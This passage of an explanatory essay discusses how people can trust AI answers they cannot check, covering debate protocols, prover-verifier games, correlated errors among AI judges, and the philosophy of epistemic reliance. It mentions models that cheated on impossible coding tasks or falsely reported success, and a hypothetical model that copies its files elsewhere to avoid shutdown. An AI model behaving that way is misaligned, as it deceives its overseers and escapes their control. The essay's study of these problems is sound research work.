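*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down in the same way, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction.

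Suppose Alice divides a false argument into four claims, and both players know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only a quarter. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error is probably only a sixteenth, so she can't gain much from a flaw she can't find herself.

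Bob could try to abuse this by assigning a low probability to every claim in an honest argument. The protocol therefore requires a correct argument to be *stable*. If each of its claims is wrong with probability at most ε, its conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any particular claim.

For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Discrediting any two of the eight would overturn this conclusion. If the two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being picked, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument that needs all twelve of its claims to be true fails if any one of them is false. If that one is picked at random, each claim has a 1 in 12 chance of being picked, so ρ is 12.

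Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if she can answer all the claims and has a stable argument. They also prove that an honest estimator with computing power not too far above a dishonest prover's can, on average, keep that prover from gaining much, even if the prover's argument is unstable. An early version of the paper had a mistake in the main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

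The protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but many mathematical proofs depend on every step, so the protocol could reject them even when they are correct. The guarantee can also require a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 64 with two claims, but it would be about 69 billion with the twelve studies. In practice, Alice would have to break her argument into a few claims at a time.

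The protocol still ends with a claim that a person judges, so it is a method for uncheckable questions. It could make debate more reliable when an AI's concepts lead to long arguments in human terms, provided the arguments are stable. If no chain of human-judgeable claims leads to the AI's conclusion, Alice has no argument to present.

### Training for answers that people can follow

Debate uses an opponent to find mistakes, but developers could also train a model to write answers whose mistakes are easy to see. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game*, using school mathematics problems with known answers.

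A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier judged correct. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the sneaky solutions and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for it to follow.

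The helpful solutions also became easier for people to follow. As training continued, human judges who had little time checked them more accurately, though nobody had trained the model on their judgements. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions.

But the model trained only for correctness also got more answers right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Part of the loss may come from writing out steps a strong model doesn't need. If the model relies on concepts people lack, the loss could be much larger, as it would have been for the device's owner if she had insisted on "green" instead of "dax".

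Developers might avoid the tax by having one model find the answer and another explain it, as Claude did when it rewrote the Riemann proof to be more readable. This is safe if a reader can check every step. If some steps can't be checked, there is a serious risk that the explanation only sounds convincing. The game offers little protection against this, because Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to decide which solutions to reward, and nobody has those for the questions people most want help with.

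Prover-verifier games can make some uncheckable answers checkable, if a short enough explanation in human terms exists. For inexpressible questions, they give the model the wrong incentive, because an answer based on a distinction the verifier can't follow earns no reward even if it is right.

### Dangers that have no name

People also have to decide what to ask. Developers test models for deception, manipulation, power seeking, resistance to shutdown and other behaviour they already know how to describe. Pierucci and colleagues argue that these categories may not cover everything that matters inside a model. They call this a problem of *construct completeness*. A test can show whether a model has a dangerous property only if someone has thought to specify that property.

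They write the path from a situation to an action as

(oₜ, hₜ, cₜ) → ξₜ → aₜ,

where oₜ is what the model observes, hₜ its earlier internal state, cₜ the task and its setting, and aₜ the action. The model's own representation of the situation, ξₜ, comes in between. An evaluator sees the action and may correctly call it "self-preservation". But ξₜ might combine how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how nearly the task is finished, in a way that no human word captures. The evaluator's label would then describe what the model did without predicting when it would do it again.

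Suppose a model copies its files to another computer whenever ξₜ is high, but evaluators have only seen this happen after a threat to shut it down. They would test it with more threats. If they stopped it from reacting to threats, they might conclude that the problem was solved, even though the model could still copy its files when it had nearly finished a task and had the right tools.

The methods above might not reveal this. An honest reporter would truthfully say whether the model was about to copy its files, but only if evaluators thought to ask. An opposing debater could raise the danger unprompted, but would have to describe it in terms the judge understood.

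Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that any current model has such a representation, and they regard the familiar categories as indispensable. Their argument is also weaker against tests that measure outcomes. If people can recognise the harm, such as a missing diamond or a copied file, they can count how often it happens whatever the model's reasons are, but the count covers only the situations they tried.

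Researchers could also start from the model, as in the search for machine-only concepts, and look for internal patterns that reliably precede harmful actions. An alarm based on such a pattern could work before anyone knew what the pattern represented, much as the owner could tell from "dax" which button to press. The alarm would help with inexpressible distinctions in a way that reporters and debates do not, but people would still have to find out what was wrong. They also could not be sure the alarm would keep working if the model changed.

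## When is it reasonable to rely on an answer one cannot interpret?

People already rely on many answers they can't interpret, mostly from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes that relativity is correct, though he struggled with first-year calculus and so suspects he could never follow the evidence for it.

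Hardwig thinks it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson couldn't do, judge or understand the expert's research. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, since no one can check more than a tiny part of what a society knows. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

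It can be reasonable to believe an AI's answer that nobody can interpret. But Hardwig says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who has studied hearts and can discuss the case with other cardiologists. If an AI's answer depends on a machine-only concept, no person at the end of the chain has the evidence, so people need some other reason to think the answer is right.

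### Five signs of an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as modest evidence that the first has more expertise. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right.

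Careful reading may not help much either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, and training removes the 90 that reviewers can spot. Its answers are now much better, but the same reviewers can't spot any of the remaining 10.

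To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI has no financial motive of its own, but it can still be biased, because the company that trains it has commercial interests and training can reward it for appearing to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both.

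An AI's credentials are mostly test scores and audits, so they depend on its track record. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something.

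Judging by track record works equally well for an AI, because anyone can see whether a bridge stands or a patient recovers, whatever concepts the AI used. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. A system that gets 0.3% of its answers wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake. The record is also a guide to new questions only if they resemble the old ones.

### Why agreement between models counts for less

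Agreement from a second expert strengthens a weak record only if the second expert would be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose devoted followers repeat whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to his testimony, even if he is usually right. Anyone can put the same question to several models, but their agreement must meet the same condition to count as further evidence.

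The effect is easy to calculate for two models that answer a yes-or-no question. Let each be wrong with probability e, whichever answer is correct, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. They are both wrong with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e),

and both right with probability 1 − 2e plus that same amount. If e is 10% and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the results are:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
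|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.56 | 86% | 6% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

One model alone would be right 90% of the time. When a second model agrees, the chance of being right rises to 98.8% if the two models' errors are independent, but only to 93.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. If acting on a wrong answer would do 20 times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, a person should act only if the chance of being right is above 20/21, or 95.2%. Agreement would then justify acting if the errors were independent, but not if they had a correlation of 0.56.

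The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

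n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these three models it gives about 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven developers or model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same average ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree on some of the questions, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

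People in the same field also share mistakes, but perhaps fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were both wrong, so better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes.

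A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but someone without an answer key wouldn't know which one was right.

Agreement still has some value. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any of its members. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was the best method it tested for picking a correct solution from 12 candidates, and attributes this to the models making different mistakes. People have to measure the value of agreement for the kind of question at hand, and they can do so only on questions whose answers they know.

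If several models share a concept that humans lack, their agreement doesn't show whether the concept suits the question. A result from a different source, such as a laboratory test, is usually better evidence than another model's answer. Disagreement between models can also be useful, because if two models give incompatible answers to an exact question, at least one answer is wrong.

### Reliability without insight

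Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with computer simulations before language models. In 2009, Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if they don't know all the elements of the process that matter to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if they could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. A climate simulation may involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, and the clerk's calculation of a language model's next word does too.

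In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* that people can be justified in believing such results without seeing through the process. In their view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, it is enough that the process is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They named four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements.
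- **Robustness:** the results survive reasonable changes to the model or its assumptions.
- **History:** similar simulations have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists have judged the assumptions and methods.

Some reasons for trusting a computer simulation apply to AI better than others. People can check a climate simulation against the physics it is meant to follow because they wrote its equations. A language model learns its own rules, so there is usually no comparable standard to check them against, though people can still compare its answers with the world. Researchers can test robustness by rewording a question or asking another model, but the second test is limited because both models can make the same mistakes. If a model relies on a distinction that humans lack, specialists can't judge whether it is sensible. In practice, much of the case for relying on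 an answer depends on the system's track record.

Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that scientists' usual reasons for trusting instruments and colleagues don't apply to AI. Scientists trust a thermometer partly because they have a theory of how it works, and a colleague partly because the colleague can justify a claim when questioned. A neural network may be as reliable as either, but scientists need different reasons to believe that it is.

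Any view that rests on reliability also faces the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. The process that produces an answer belongs to many types at once, and these may have different success rates. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of medical questions, 80% of questions about drugs, and 60% of questions about drugs of a new kind. Someone who asks about a drug of a new kind needs to know that the 60% figure is the relevant one.

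That is easy when people can see that the drug is new. But an AI's success rate may depend on a difference people can't see. Before she noticed the hum, the device's owner couldn't have told when "green" was a good translation of "dax", so she would have applied the average success rate to every case.

Durán has since extended the account to machine learning. He counts a system's technical performance, the scientific practices around it and scrutiny by a research community as signs of reliability. He and Karin Jongsma also argued in 2021 that a reliable medical AI can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis without justifying a treatment, which also depends on what the patient wants. These replies give people more guidance on when to rely on a system, but hidden differences between cases remain a problem because a research community can scrutinise only the differences it knows about or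 can discover.

A process can also be reliable before anyone has reason to think so. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief was still irrational. Even if BonJour was wrong about Norman, people deciding whether to use an AI need evidence that it is reliable, and that evidence is hard to get for questions whose answers they can't check.

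### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Researchers can measure an AI's reliability only on questions whose answers they know or later find out. For other questions, they have to assume that the measured reliability carries over. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about safety research. A team might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones, but the team can't measure whether it has without some other way to judge the new tests.

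A high score alone can't show whether a system's answers are reliable, because very different systems can get the same score, as the direct translator and the human simulator did in the vault example. But researchers can study how well a model's skills carry over by testing it on hard questions whose answers they know but withheld during training.

Early results were encouraging. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this more finely. Their measure of difficulty came from the recorded answers of thousands of models, using a formula from school testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a right answer is

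1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 points higher succeeds 88% of the time. The researchers split each of six sets of questions into ten difficulty levels, trained models on a single level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and some models did worse than before training.

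Human ideas of difficulty also did not reliably predict which questions were hard for the models. In a set of competition mathematics problems, the number of steps in the solution had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how hard the problem was for the models. So people who train an AI on questions they find easy may misjudge how far it has to generalise, because those questions may not be easy for the AI.

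These were small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them to imitate given answers. The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easier problems improved performance on harder ones with most methods, but not with plain imitation. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, however, the benefit was close to zero or negative. This is a worse sign for unfamiliar concepts than for long calculations, because a question that depends on a new concept may differ from the training problems in form as well as difficulty.

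In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which methods for getting true answers out of a model fail. Some of the methods learned from easy labelled examples and others used no labels. When the researchers added a character who endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

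A probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. The unlabelled examples were nearly all safe, as they would be in ordinary use. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the probe ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, but in a model with 8 billion the figure was only 67%. No other method that worked without the true labels got above 75%. Skills can therefore carry over surprisingly far, but success with one model didn't predict success with another. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where there is no answer key.

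Bowkis and colleagues suggest better tests. One uses tasks that only experts can check, so that the experts can score how well other people do with an AI's help. Another uses research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended. If reliability held up as the gap in difficulty grew and as the form of the questions changed, it would be more reasonable to expect it to hold a little further. It would still be much less reasonable to rely on the AI for a question unlike any in the tests.

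### When two reliable systems disagree

Each question discussed so far has had a right answer, even if nobody could check it. An underspecified question has no right answer until somebody decides what the question means.

Suppose a town of 100 households asks two AIs whether a new tax policy would be good for people. Both could correctly predict that 80 households would gain £500 a year each and the 20 poorest would lose £1,000 each, and still give different answers.

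| What "good for people" means | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total income rises | £40,000 − £20,000 = £20,000 | Yes |
| Most households gain | 80 of 100 | Yes |
| The poorest households gain | Each loses £1,000 | No |
| Total benefit rises, counting the poorest households' money three times | £40,000 − £60,000 = −£20,000 | No |

If the poorest households' money counts w times as much as other people's, the total is 40,000 − 20,000w, so the answer changes when w passes 2. The town can't work out what w should be by collecting more data about the policy. One AI could use a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 3 without either making a mistake. The town can't compare their track records on this question until it decides what counts as success.

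The town can find out whether the disagreement is about facts by giving each AI the other's definition. If each then gives the answer the other gave before, they agree about what the policy would do. If the first AI still answers yes under the second's definition, which counts the poorest households' money three times, at least one of them has the facts or the arithmetic wrong.

A vote among ten AIs wouldn't help, because a unanimous "yes" might only mean that all ten had chosen the same meaning. The town can't rely on an AI's confidence as a warning either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, and measured how much of the variation in each method's truth scores came from the maths. A result of 50% would mean the method was equally confident about both. Every method that didn't use the true labels scored below 60%, so these methods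 were nearly as confident about the political claims as about the maths.

The swap works only if both AIs can state their definitions. An AI might judge what is good for people by a distinction that nobody has a word for. The town could compare the AI's judgments with its own on simple cases, but even if they matched, they might differ on the complicated cases it wanted help with.

### Philosophical questions with no agreed test

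People face the same difficulty when they extend a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith argues that much of philosophy consists of extending concepts in this way. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices here, yet we may care a great deal that an AI extends them as we would on reflection. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, though it might not be the only correct kind. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of this, and worries more about whether they will be inclined to do it.

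Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives manipulation as a case with very high stakes. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify, and an AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any human will face stranger cases. It might not be able to explain the situation to anyone. Even if it could, it might know that people's answer would depend on how it phrased the question. It would then have to decide which phrasing was manipulative before it could ask.

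He doesn't think people must settle all of philosophy before they build such systems. Humans often get philosophical questions wrong and usually have a chance to correct themselves, and nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. An AI could also have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still behave honestly whenever it matters. This seems right for ordinary cases, though people would have trouble telling in advance how closely schmonesty matches honesty.

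Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, is more worried. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he also links philosophy to handling unfamiliar situations, and observes that philosophical debates tend to last for centuries without reaching consensus. Developers can train an AI on mathematics because they can tell when a proof is right, but they don't have a comparable set of settled philosophical answers to train it on. AI could therefore speed up technology more than it speeds up the thinking needed to use technology well. Dai hopes people might come to understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, so that they could recognise it without already knowing the conclusion.

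Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for more optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AIs could do it quickly. They could also help find ways to make other AIs better at it. And whatever lets humans know things about philosophy can presumably be copied. The last reason is the strongest, because it doesn't require anyone to have a theory of good philosophy first. But an AI that copies human philosophers will copy their disagreements too, and speed doesn't help people tell which of its new arguments are good.

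People can check an eclipse prediction by waiting for the eclipse, but they can't check a philosophical answer that way. They can still check whether the argument for it contradicts itself or misstates a fact, and whether they accept its conclusion after hearing the best objections. Their acceptance is some evidence that the AI has extended a concept as they would want, but only if it doesn't result from how the AI chose to present the case. They could test for this by having different groups hear the arguments in different orders and from different systems. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, their approval would reflect the presentation more than the answer.
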